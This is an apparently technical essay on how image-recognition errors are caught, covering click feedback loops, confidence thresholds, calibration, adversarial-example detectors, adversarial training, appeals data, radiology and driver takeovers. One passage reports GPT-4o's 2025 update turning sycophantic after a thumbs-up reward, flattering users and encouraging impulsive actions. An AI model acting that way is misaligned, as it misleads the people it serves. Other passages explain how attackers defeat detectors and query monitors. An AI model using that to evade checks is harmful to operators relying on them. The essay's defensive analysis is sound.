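If s is the share of displays that go to baskets, each round changes it as follows:

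s / (1 − s) in the next round = s / (1 − s) in this round × 12 / 8

The ratio of baskets to handbags grows by half each round, although shoppers' tastes never change. By the seventh round, most of the pictures under "handbag" have the wrong label. The click-through rate has risen by more than a fifth, so an operator who watches only that number will think the system is improving.

The loop can also correct errors. If shoppers clicked 8 per cent of the baskets and 12 per cent of the handbags, the share of baskets would fall below 1 per cent by the seventh round. Training on clicks therefore reduces errors when people prefer correctly labelled pictures and increases them when they don't.

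Position can keep a wrong picture on top even when people prefer the right one. Suppose the wrong picture, a basket, starts in a place that users look at 80 per cent of the time, and the right one, a handbag, starts in a place that they look at 20 per cent of the time. Of the users who look, 10 per cent click the basket and 15 per cent click the handbag. In 1,000 displays the basket gets 80 clicks and the handbag 30. If the system ranks by clicks, the basket stays on top, and after ten rounds it leads by 800 to 300, so the extra data make the wrong order look better supported.

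Occasionally swapping the two pictures at random would reveal that shoppers prefer the handbag. It would not help with the baskets in the table, because shoppers actually prefer those. Only checking the labels themselves can stop that loop. If annotators checked a random 1,000 of the displayed pictures in each round, they would find about 10 per cent of labels wrong in the first round and about 14 per cent in the second. That difference would probably be clear enough to act on by the second round.

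### Thumbs up for flattery

OpenAI had a comparable problem with text in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up records that a user approved of an answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

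OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. But it says that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

As with the baskets, the usual measurements looked good, although the update went through only one round of training and release and so is not a full example of a loop. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's offline tests generally found no problem, though none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

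OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when tests with users look good. A shop could adopt a similar rule and refuse to release a recognition model whose error rate on the audit sample has risen, no matter how many clicks the model gets.

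## Checks that use no human reaction

A check that uses no data on users is not affected by fake clicks or new page designs. A model-internal check needs only the image and the model's computations, so it can work before anybody has seen the label. It also works on a shopper's own photograph, which seldom gets more than one human reaction. The drawback is that the evidence usually comes from the same network that made the mistake.

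### Confidence thresholds

The simplest model-internal check accepts a label if its confidence score, the softmax share of the winning class, reaches a threshold. Otherwise the system gives no answer or passes the picture to a person or a slower model. Researchers call this selective classification. For a threshold τ, two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of pictures whose labels the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

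coverage = (pictures with confidence ≥ τ) / (all pictures)

selective risk = (wrong labels with confidence ≥ τ) / (pictures with confidence ≥ τ)

Suppose a model labels ten photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41, and the labels at 0.97, 0.62 and 0.41 are wrong (illustrative figures). Without a threshold, the error rate is 30 per cent. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts seven labels, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70 per cent and the selective risk is about 14 per cent. To exclude the remaining error, at 0.97, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.98 and accept only two labels.

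*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured the same trade-off on 10,000 test pictures, using a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cat, dog and automobile.

| Coverage | Wrong labels accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |

The 1,000 pictures with the lowest confidence, a tenth of the total, contained 425 of the 708 errors. Someone who reviewed only those pictures would find 60 per cent of the errors, and more than two in five of the labels they checked would be wrong. Few user signals are likely to identify errors as efficiently.

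Setting the threshold still takes some human work, because the operator needs correctly labelled pictures to find out how many errors a given threshold lets through. Gogulapati required a statistical guarantee that at most 5 per cent of the accepted labels were wrong. With 1,000 labelled pictures, the system could accept 84.8 per cent of the test pictures, but with 250 only 70.8 per cent. The guarantee applies only to pictures of the same kind as the labelled ones, so a shop that starts to sell garden tools would need a new labelled sample.

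### Calibration

A threshold works if wrong labels tend to have lower scores than right ones, even if the scores are far too high. In Gogulapati's experiment, the average confidence on 1,000 pictures was 98.1 per cent, but only 92.4 per cent of the labels were right. Reading a score of 0.95 as a 95 per cent chance of being right requires calibrating the model first.

The usual measure of miscalibration sorts the pictures into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group i contains n_i of the n pictures, the expected calibration error is:

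ECE = Σ_i (n_i / n) × |average confidence_i − accuracy_i|

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax step:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

They choose T using a set of labelled pictures. A value above 1 lowers the confidence and a value below 1 raises it. In the handbag example at the start, with raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, a T of 2 would lower the confidence in "handbag" from 59 to 48 per cent. The label stays the same, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

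For EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.03 on pictures not used to choose T. Because EVA-02 labels about 90 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly and no score can exceed 100 per cent, overconfidence can explain at most about 10 points of the original 26-point gap. Its scores must have been mostly too low, so an operator cannot assume that every network is overconfident.

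Calibration does little to improve the trade-off in the table, because it hardly changes how the pictures rank by confidence. The most confident 80 per cent are nearly the same before and after. But calibration makes the scores of different models comparable, which helps an operator decide when to use a larger model. Hao and colleagues propose a method in which a small model labels every picture first, and a larger one takes over where the calibrated scores for similar pictures suggest that it would do clearly better.

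According to Gogulapati's figures, the 2,000 pictures labelled with the least confidence contained 610 of the 708 errors. If a larger model relabelled just these pictures, a fifth of the total, with an assumed accuracy of 90 per cent, the number of errors would fall to about 298.

### Confident errors

Errors made with high confidence pass any practical threshold. Researchers call them "unknown unknowns" because the confidence score doesn't reveal them. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini trained a model only on pictures of zebras, birds and trains, and it labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

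Softmax divides 100 per cent among the classes on the list, and this list had no class for aeroplanes. If the raw score for "bird" is 7.6 points higher than each of the other two, its share is 99.9 per cent. That percentage shows that the picture resembled a bird much more than a zebra or a train, but not how closely it resembled a bird.

Han and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing two measures of similarity between pictures, one from the model and one from the nouns in captions that people had written. The model may group the aeroplane with birds, while the captions group it with other aeroplanes. If the two measures differ strongly for a confidently labelled picture, the label is suspect. The team added the suspect pictures to the training data with correct labels, retrained the model and repeated the process. This exposed many of the errors and lowered the model's confidence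 in others, so that a confidence threshold could catch them. The method needs no reaction to a label, but it needs people to describe the pictures, which would be expensive for a large catalogue.

Confidence can also be a poor guide when a model is bad at a task. *ViLU* (2025) reports that CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with written descriptions, correctly labelled only 35.8 per cent of the satellite images in a set called EuroSAT. A standard confidence score separated its right labels from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.641, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A separately trained error detector did better, but an operator can train one only with examples of right and wrong labels.

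### Unfamiliar pictures

Some checks test whether a picture resembles the training data. Before a network calculates its raw scores, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features. A detector of unfamiliar inputs stores the features of the training pictures, or their average for each class, and flags a new picture if its distance from them exceeds a threshold. For example, a picture of an aeroplane may be closer to the bird pictures than to the zebra pictures, but still much further from the bird pictures than any picture of a real bird is.

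However, how familiar a picture looks does not always show whether its label is right. The network may correctly label a handbag photographed in strange light, but label an ordinary picture of a round tote bag "bucket" because it resembles a typical bucket. In Gogulapati's test, distance alone had an AUC of 0.82 for finding errors, compared with 0.92 for confidence. Adding distance to two confidence measures lowered the AUC to 0.88, though the test used a very simple kind of distance and a single training run.

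*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 checks on ImageNet networks. The test pictures included drawings and other renditions, artificially corrupted photographs, and natural photographs that are difficult for networks to classify. The table shows the average AUC of four of the checks on three of the networks.

| Check | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
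| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance from class averages | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance from nearest training pictures | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Plain confidence is the oldest of these checks and needs the least computation, yet it is still hard to beat. On the first network, the distance from class averages did worse than guessing because it tended to give right labels more suspicious scores than wrong ones.

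Shin and Kim found that most feature distances measure how clearly a picture belongs to one class rather than another, which the confidence score already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It compares what is left with correctly labelled training pictures of the predicted class, then combines the result with the confidence score. The method matched or beat confidence alone in 379 of 385 tests, and in the other six it was worse by at most 0.0002.

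The improvement is small, at less than 0.01 for each network in the table. CANARY also cannot detect a picture that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect the network measures, so it might well miss the round tote bag. All the test pictures belonged to classes on the networks' lists, so the results provide little evidence about objects with no class of their own, such as the aeroplane. Researchers designed many of these detectors for such objects.

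### Detectors of adversarial examples

The checks above deal mainly with accidental errors. An adversarial example is harder to catch because its maker can also try to get past the check. Many researchers hoped that altered pictures would have some detectable property, so that a system could reject them even if it couldn't label them correctly.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, taken from seven papers, for detecting altered pictures. Some used a second network trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the picture or the network, or checked whether blurring or random changes affected the label.

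Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. When the attacker knew how the detector worked, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three made attacks only slightly harder, and two helped only with simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One of the second networks caught 98 per cent of altered digits from an attacker who was unaware of it, but none from an attacker who knew about it.

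A detector's success rate therefore depends largely on who moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that if attackers must commit to one method first, the defender can collect their pictures and train a detector on them. If the detector comes first, attackers can adapt to it. Both sides may move repeatedly in practice. A detector can still help against people who reuse old altered pictures, but it will probably become less useful over time.

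Most later defences also failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers defeated seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and then all 13 of the 2018 to 2020 defences they examined.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), published in November, is one of the newest attempts. It adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained on pictures altered to fool both networks. The system accepts a label only if the verifier also gives it a high enough probability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set each detector to reject about 5 per cent of ordinary pictures and tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector missed.

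| Detector and type of alteration | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, small limit per pixel | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Feature distance, small limit per pixel | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Verifier, small limit per pixel | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, limit on total change | 96% | 95% | 38% |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers. The confidence threshold worked well for accidental errors but is almost useless against deliberate alterations, because an attacker can give a wrong label as high a confidence score as a right one. The verifier is clearly better but still missed more than half of the alterations it was trained to detect. When the limit was on the total change instead of the change per pixel, it missed nearly all the alterations on two of the three datasets.

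The improvement came from the special training, not from having two networks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left that training out in a separate test on CIFAR-10, the share of missed pictures rose from 54 to almost 100 per cent.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as recognition

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an altered picture is nearly as hard as labelling it correctly.

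A detector works up to some distance ε on a handbag photograph if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. If somebody alters the photograph by at most ε/2 and such a detector rejects the result, one could still recover the right label by searching all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture the detector accepts.

The search must succeed, because the original photograph is in that range. It may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector also labels it correctly. A reliable detector for distance ε therefore yields a reliable classifier for distance ε/2. Tramèr also proved the reverse.

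The search would take far too long to produce a useful classifier, but the proof can be used to test whether a claim is plausible. At the time, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10 were about 79 per cent accurate when attackers could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector that achieved 90 per cent for changes of 8 steps would imply a classifier that achieved 90 per cent for changes of 4, which would have been a breakthrough. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any known.

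Tramèr thinks a slow method is unlikely to achieve such a breakthrough, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the search adds no data. The failure of so many detectors in later tests supports this view.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to prevent errors, not detect them. During training, the developer repeatedly looks for a small change, δ, that makes the network's answer as bad as possible, and adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. The aim is to minimise the average, over all training pictures x with labels y, of:

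max over δ of loss(x + δ, y), where no colour value changes by more than ε

The finished network labels pictures in the usual way but does not flag doubtful labels, so an operator who wants to find them needs a separate check.

This defence has held up best. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist altered pictures. The table shows the most robust network for each of three image sets.

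| Image set | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, the attack still changes the label of about one in five pictures that the network would otherwise get right. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures can differ a lot in how often the attack succeeds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one network whose accuracy is 79.1 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 53.1 per cent under attack.

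Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than normally trained networks with the same architecture. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 photographs, ten of them adversarial. A robust network would prevent at most ten errors and cause about 850 new ones. For a handbag search, this is clearly worse than using a normally trained network. Adversarial training could be worthwhile where attacks are common or a single successful attack does great harm.

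According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training also protects poorly against kinds of alteration not used in the training, and it is harder to apply to larger models. Certified defences can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a label, but that size is typically so small that larger changes can still be invisible to people. The paper concludes that no current defence is satisfactory overall for the models companies now use.

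Attackers may not need to keep their changes tiny. Gilmer and colleagues mention people who illegally stream boxing matches and crop or re-film the picture to evade automatic detection. Their viewers don't mind, as long as they can follow the fight. A seller who wants a sand bucket to appear among the handbags can try different photographs, angles and backgrounds until one works. A network that resists invisible changes may still misclassify such a picture, although most shoppers would recognise the bucket at once.

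### Watching the sequence of queries

Attackers who can't inspect the model have to learn from its answers, typically by sending it many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each picture alone. The detector is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries.

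For each account, the system keeps a history of recent pictures. A separate network, E, turns each picture into a short list of numbers such that similar pictures get similar lists. When a new picture x arrives, the system finds the k most similar pictures in the account's history and calculates the average distance to them:

d(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖

If the average is below a threshold, the account has sent suspiciously many near-copies. The operator can then close the account immediately, or wait for a random number of further queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query led to detection.

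In the team's tests, the method detected the leading attacks of this type and still worked when attackers tried to disguise their queries. An attacker can open another account after each detection, so the researchers measure success by how many accounts an attack uses up. As with forged clicks, the defence makes an attack harder but not impossible.

The method cannot detect an adversarial example prepared on a different model, because the attacker needs to send only the finished picture. Such pictures often fool the target model too. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a form of adversarial training that deals with these cases.

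They set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm. But they calculated this rate from unrelated pictures in random order, whereas real shoppers often photograph the same bag several times. With k = 50, three repeated photographs would hardly lower the average distance, but a seller who uploads 50 nearly identical catalogue pictures might look like an attacker. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on real traffic before closing any accounts. Storing the history is also a privacy risk, though a smaller one if it contains only the short lists of numbers and not the photographs.

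### Disagreement among models

An operator can also run several models on the same picture and flag the label if they disagree. This catches an error unless the other models make the same one, which happens less often when the models' errors are more independent.

Suppose a second model is wrong on 10 per cent of pictures, whether or not the first is wrong, and that two wrong labels coincide one time in five. It will then repeat 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of the first model's errors, so the check catches 98 per cent of them. But if the second model is wrong on 60 per cent of the pictures that the first gets wrong, and their wrong labels coincide 70 per cent of the time, it will repeat 42 per cent of the errors. (All these figures are illustrative.)

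Evidence from language models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers independently at random would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97 per cent of the time. Some models from different companies agreed as often, including one from Google and one from Writer that agreed 99.9 per cent of the time, although no public information connects them. These pairs are extreme, but the paper also found that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

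Vision-language models can share errors about pictures too. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer and largely ignored the picture. A model may, for instance, rely on what is usually true of such scenes. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is, but they do show that a label can be wrong even when three models confidently agree on it.

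Hao and colleagues find mistakes in existing labels by flagging any label that two models both reject. The operator can also require both models to be highly confident. A stricter requirement produces fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes. They stress that the method works better the more independent the models are. It would therefore make sense to choose models with different training data, even if one is slightly less accurate.

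### Rechecking by a vision-language model

A large vision-language model is an obvious check on a shop's classifier because it has learned from a much wider range of pictures and text, but it is not always more accurate. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people carefully relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes, because many of the original labels were wrong or incomplete. They then tested several models against both sets.

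| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Pictures with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |

The last column covers pictures that show only one ImageNet class, which is not the one in the original label. GPT-4o was less accurate than EVA-02 overall but did better on these pictures. EVA-02 had learned from ImageNet's labels and had probably picked up some of their typical mistakes. A less accurate model can therefore be more useful as a second check if it makes different errors.

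GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are probably more accurate. But even an accurate model can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. If a model rechecks 10,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and contradicts 18 per cent of the right ones, it raises about 1,780 false alarms. Even if it also catches every error, only about one flag in 19 will be correct. In practice the share of correct flags should be higher, because deciding whether a picture shows a handbag is easier than choosing from 1,000 classes.

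The answer options offered to a model also affect the result. Kisel and colleagues gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent lower when the wrong options were classes that networks often confuse with the right one than when they were random. An operator who tests a rechecking model by asking it to choose between "handbag" and "giraffe" will overestimate how well it can tell a handbag from a bucket.

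In a smaller study, annotators rechecked pictures for which GPT-4o's label differed from the new, carefully made labels. They saw labels from several sources without knowing which came from the model. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they replaced the label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it. A second model can therefore help find mistakes even in an audit sample. Some annotators may have accepted a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so the true share of mistakes could be somewhat lower.

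## User signals and automated checks compared and combined

A shopper who has the bag can check the recognition result against the bag itself, while a second model can use only the photograph. The table compares user checks with automated checks, which here include confidence scores, detectors of altered pictures and second models.

| | User check | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| When the verdict arrives | After people have seen the result, often many times | Before anyone sees it |
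| What it adds | Knowledge from outside the picture | A measure of doubt, or another model's opinion, based on the same pixels |
| Errors it can reach | Those that people see, recognise and care about | Those that leave a model unsure or make models disagree, even on pictures nobody has seen |
| Who can corrupt it | Anyone with enough accounts | Anyone who can alter the picture |
| What it costs | Exposure to errors, some privacy and an audit sample | Computing time and labelled pictures for setting the threshold |

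An attacker normally needs a different method to defeat each check, because altering an image's pixels does not fool shoppers and clicks from fake accounts do not change the automated check's confidence score. This advantage disappears if the operator trains the automated check on clicks, because forged clicks can then corrupt both.

How long an operator can wait for human reactions depends on the harm an error does in the meantime.

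### Image and product search

If a shop's image recognition mislabels a bucket as a handbag, a shopper loses only a second or two, and popular products get plenty of reactions. The shop can therefore let users find some of its errors. But a click may reflect the product's price or looks rather than a correct label, and a missing click may mean that nobody looked.

Sellers react too, and they have more at stake. They lose money when a marketplace wrongly takes down a product, so they have a good reason to complain. Kieran Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaints that large platforms reported in the EU for the second half of 2025. Google Shopping reversed 90.3 per cent of the decisions that users complained about, SHEIN 93.5 per cent and Amazon 67.1 per cent.

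These rates are high, but it is unclear how many of the decisions involved pictures. A seller may also win by sending a missing document or a better photograph, in which case the first decision may have been right on the evidence available. Sellers also complain only about errors that hurt them, so a seller whose bucket is wrongly listed as a handbag will not report the mistake if the bucket sells well there.

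### Appeals in content moderation

When a platform wrongly removes a picture, other users can't see the mistake, but the person who posted it can appeal. Euronews (2026) reports that Facebook wrongly removed a Czech photographer's pictures under its rules on nudity and sexual activity.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can contest such decisions through the platform's complaint system. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, dates these figures to 17 February 2026. Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 9.6 per cent at YouTube.

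All these figures combine pictures with text, video and other content, and a rate for images alone is hard to get. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that even Pinterest files almost all its decisions under the description "Pin", which can mean an image, a video or other media.

A reversal rate of 39 per cent does not mean that 39 per cent of removals are wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest. But reversals can still show that there are at least a certain number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, start from a simple inequality:

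reversed removals ≤ wrongful removals

If the reversals are justified, the number of errors is at least the number of reversals, and it is higher if some people with a good case never appeal. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 removals, so at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong. If the platform had promised to keep errors below 3 per cent, or 30,000 items, it has missed its target. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36 per cent of the reversals were unjustified, since 1 − 30,000/47,000 = 0.36.

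A platform may reverse a decision without admitting an error. Meta also restores content when circumstances change, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A platform may also change its rules, receive new evidence or restore a picture as a goodwill gesture. The inequality holds only for reversals where the platform applied the same rules to the same evidence and reached a different result.

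The reversals must also come from the same set of removals they are compared with. TikTok told the EU that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6 per cent in the second half of 2025, which would make 2.4 per cent of its automated removals wrong. By Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. That is 2.8 per cent of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, and 4.2 per cent of the 169 million such actions in the EU's database.

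Both percentages are higher than 2.4, but they don't prove that TikTok overstated its precision. Some complaints may concern suspended accounts, decisions made by people, or removals from before July. Agarwal and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most likely explanation when reversals exceed the limit, and recommend ruling it out first.

Appeals by people whose pictures were removed don't reveal harmful pictures that the system left up. A platform depends on reports from other users to find these, and the reports give a similar bound. Suppose a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports of items it had missed. Even if every removal was right, the platform found at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88 per cent, of the harmful items. The million has to include every removal of that kind of content, or the calculated limit will be too low.

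Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports to find less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the amount of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the exceptions. Waiting for user reports can prevent harmless pictures from being removed by mistake, but it also means that someone has to see a harmful picture before it is reported.

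A platform can improve its reversal figures simply by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any errors. Reviewers may also repeat the original mistake if they follow the same faulty rulebook. Independent reviewers are a partial remedy. They ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, though people who take a dispute that far may have unusually strong cases. Reviewers also need to see the content they are judging, but Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide it in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

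### Radiology reports

Hospitals have better evidence than shops or social networks because a trained person examines every scan and writes a report on what it shows. Comparing that report with the AI's finding takes no extra work from the radiologist, which helps because radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*).

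In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a tool that looks for blood clots in the lung arteries. The tool and the radiologists agreed on 96.7 per cent of scans. The tool alone found a clot in 1.7 per cent, and the radiologist alone in 1.6 per cent.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool reported, and in the second year only 12 per cent. A check that used the radiologists' reports as the truth would show the tool's precision rising from 70 to 88 per cent, although its core functions had stayed the same. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

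Later scans also don't settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the tool had not detected. In 54 per cent of these cases, neither a radiologist nor the tool found a clot on the second scan. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8 per cent of patients had a second scan so soon, and they were probably not typical.

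Studies of bleeding in the head show more directly how often reports are wrong. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared routine reports and an AI system with a separate reference standard for 495 scans.

| | Bleeds missed, out of 197 | False alarms, out of 298 scans without a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | 16 (8.1%) | 11 (3.7%) |
| AI system | 8 (4.1%) | 46 (15.4%) |

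The radiologists' reports missed twice as many bleeds as the AI but raised far fewer false alarms. When the two disagree, the radiologist may therefore be wrong. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* describes a patient who had fallen and had a bleed that the AI identified but the radiologist did not report.

Comparing radiologists' reports with AI results is also feasible on a large scale. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covered 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices, of which an AI system had flagged 13,569. ChatGPT extracted the radiologists' findings from the reports, and radiologists reviewed 200 random cases to establish whether there was a bleed. In these cases, the original radiologists had missed 6.4 per cent of the bleeds, even with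 the AI's help. The study also found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, a pattern that a single disagreement between a radiologist and the AI could not have revealed.

Reports can be hard to interpret, however. Flanders and colleagues had radiologists read 1,726 reports, mostly ones that seemed to contradict the AI, and 14 per cent were too vague or incomplete to judge. A report that says only "no change" can't be interpreted without the previous one. Language models that read the reports made mistakes, such as counting a bruise on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

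In this study, too, the radiologists could see the AI's result before they finished their reports. A hospital could get more independent evidence by recording radiologists' first impressions of a random sample of scans before showing them the AI's findings. This would have required little change at the hospitals with the clot-detection tool, because alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

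### Driver takeovers

Many cars can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. If the driver brakes or turns the wheel, the system may have overlooked something on the road. But drivers also take over for many other reasons.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and car data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases, which left 6,206. A check that counted every takeover as a recognition error would therefore have been wrong, or at least unsupported, in more than three out of five cases.

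The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them, the recorded signals omitted a vehicle that was visible ahead in the video, registered it late or contradicted the video in some other way. These mismatches don't prove that the car made a recognition error, because about two-thirds of all the recordings came from cars running the manufacturer's own system, and the researchers couldn't see which vehicle that system had selected to follow. Still, about one in eight videos contained a suspicious case, which is often enough to make reviewing them worthwhile.

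The bigger problem is timing. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of four seconds. They looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

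A driver thus takes over when the danger is already present and often still growing, so an automated check has to come first here. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) tested a vision-language model on 221 video clips of takeovers. In 88.7 per cent of them, the model gave a warning in the last five seconds before the driver acted. Every clip contained a takeover, so a model that warned constantly would have scored 100 per cent. Interpreting the result therefore requires a false-alarm rate from ordinary driving. Still, testing a warning system on past takeovers seems more sensible than relying on the next takeover to reveal an error.

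### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose an automated check misses 30 per cent of errors and a user check misses 40 per cent. The share that both miss is:

missed by both = 0.30 × P(user check misses an error | automated check missed it)

If the misses are independent, the second factor is 0.40 and both checks miss the same 12 per cent of errors. If users miss every error that the automated check misses, the factor is 1 and both miss the same 30 per cent, so the user check finds no additional errors. In the best case, the two checks never miss the same error, so together they find every error.

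Detecting more wrong labels usually means more false alarms. In an illustrative set of 10,000 labels, 100 are wrong, the automated check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct labels, and the user check wrongly flags 3 per cent. An operator can act when either check flags a label, or only when both do.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
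| Automated check alone | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| User check alone | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Either check, independent | 88 | 777 | 10% |
| Both checks, independent | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| Either check, full overlap | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Both checks, full overlap | 60 | 297 | 17% |

If the two checks are independent, the operator can flag an image when either check flags it, which finds most of the errors, or only when both do, which makes most flags justified. If the checks always flag the same images, neither rule is better than using one check alone. The amount of overlap therefore matters as much as the accuracy of each check.

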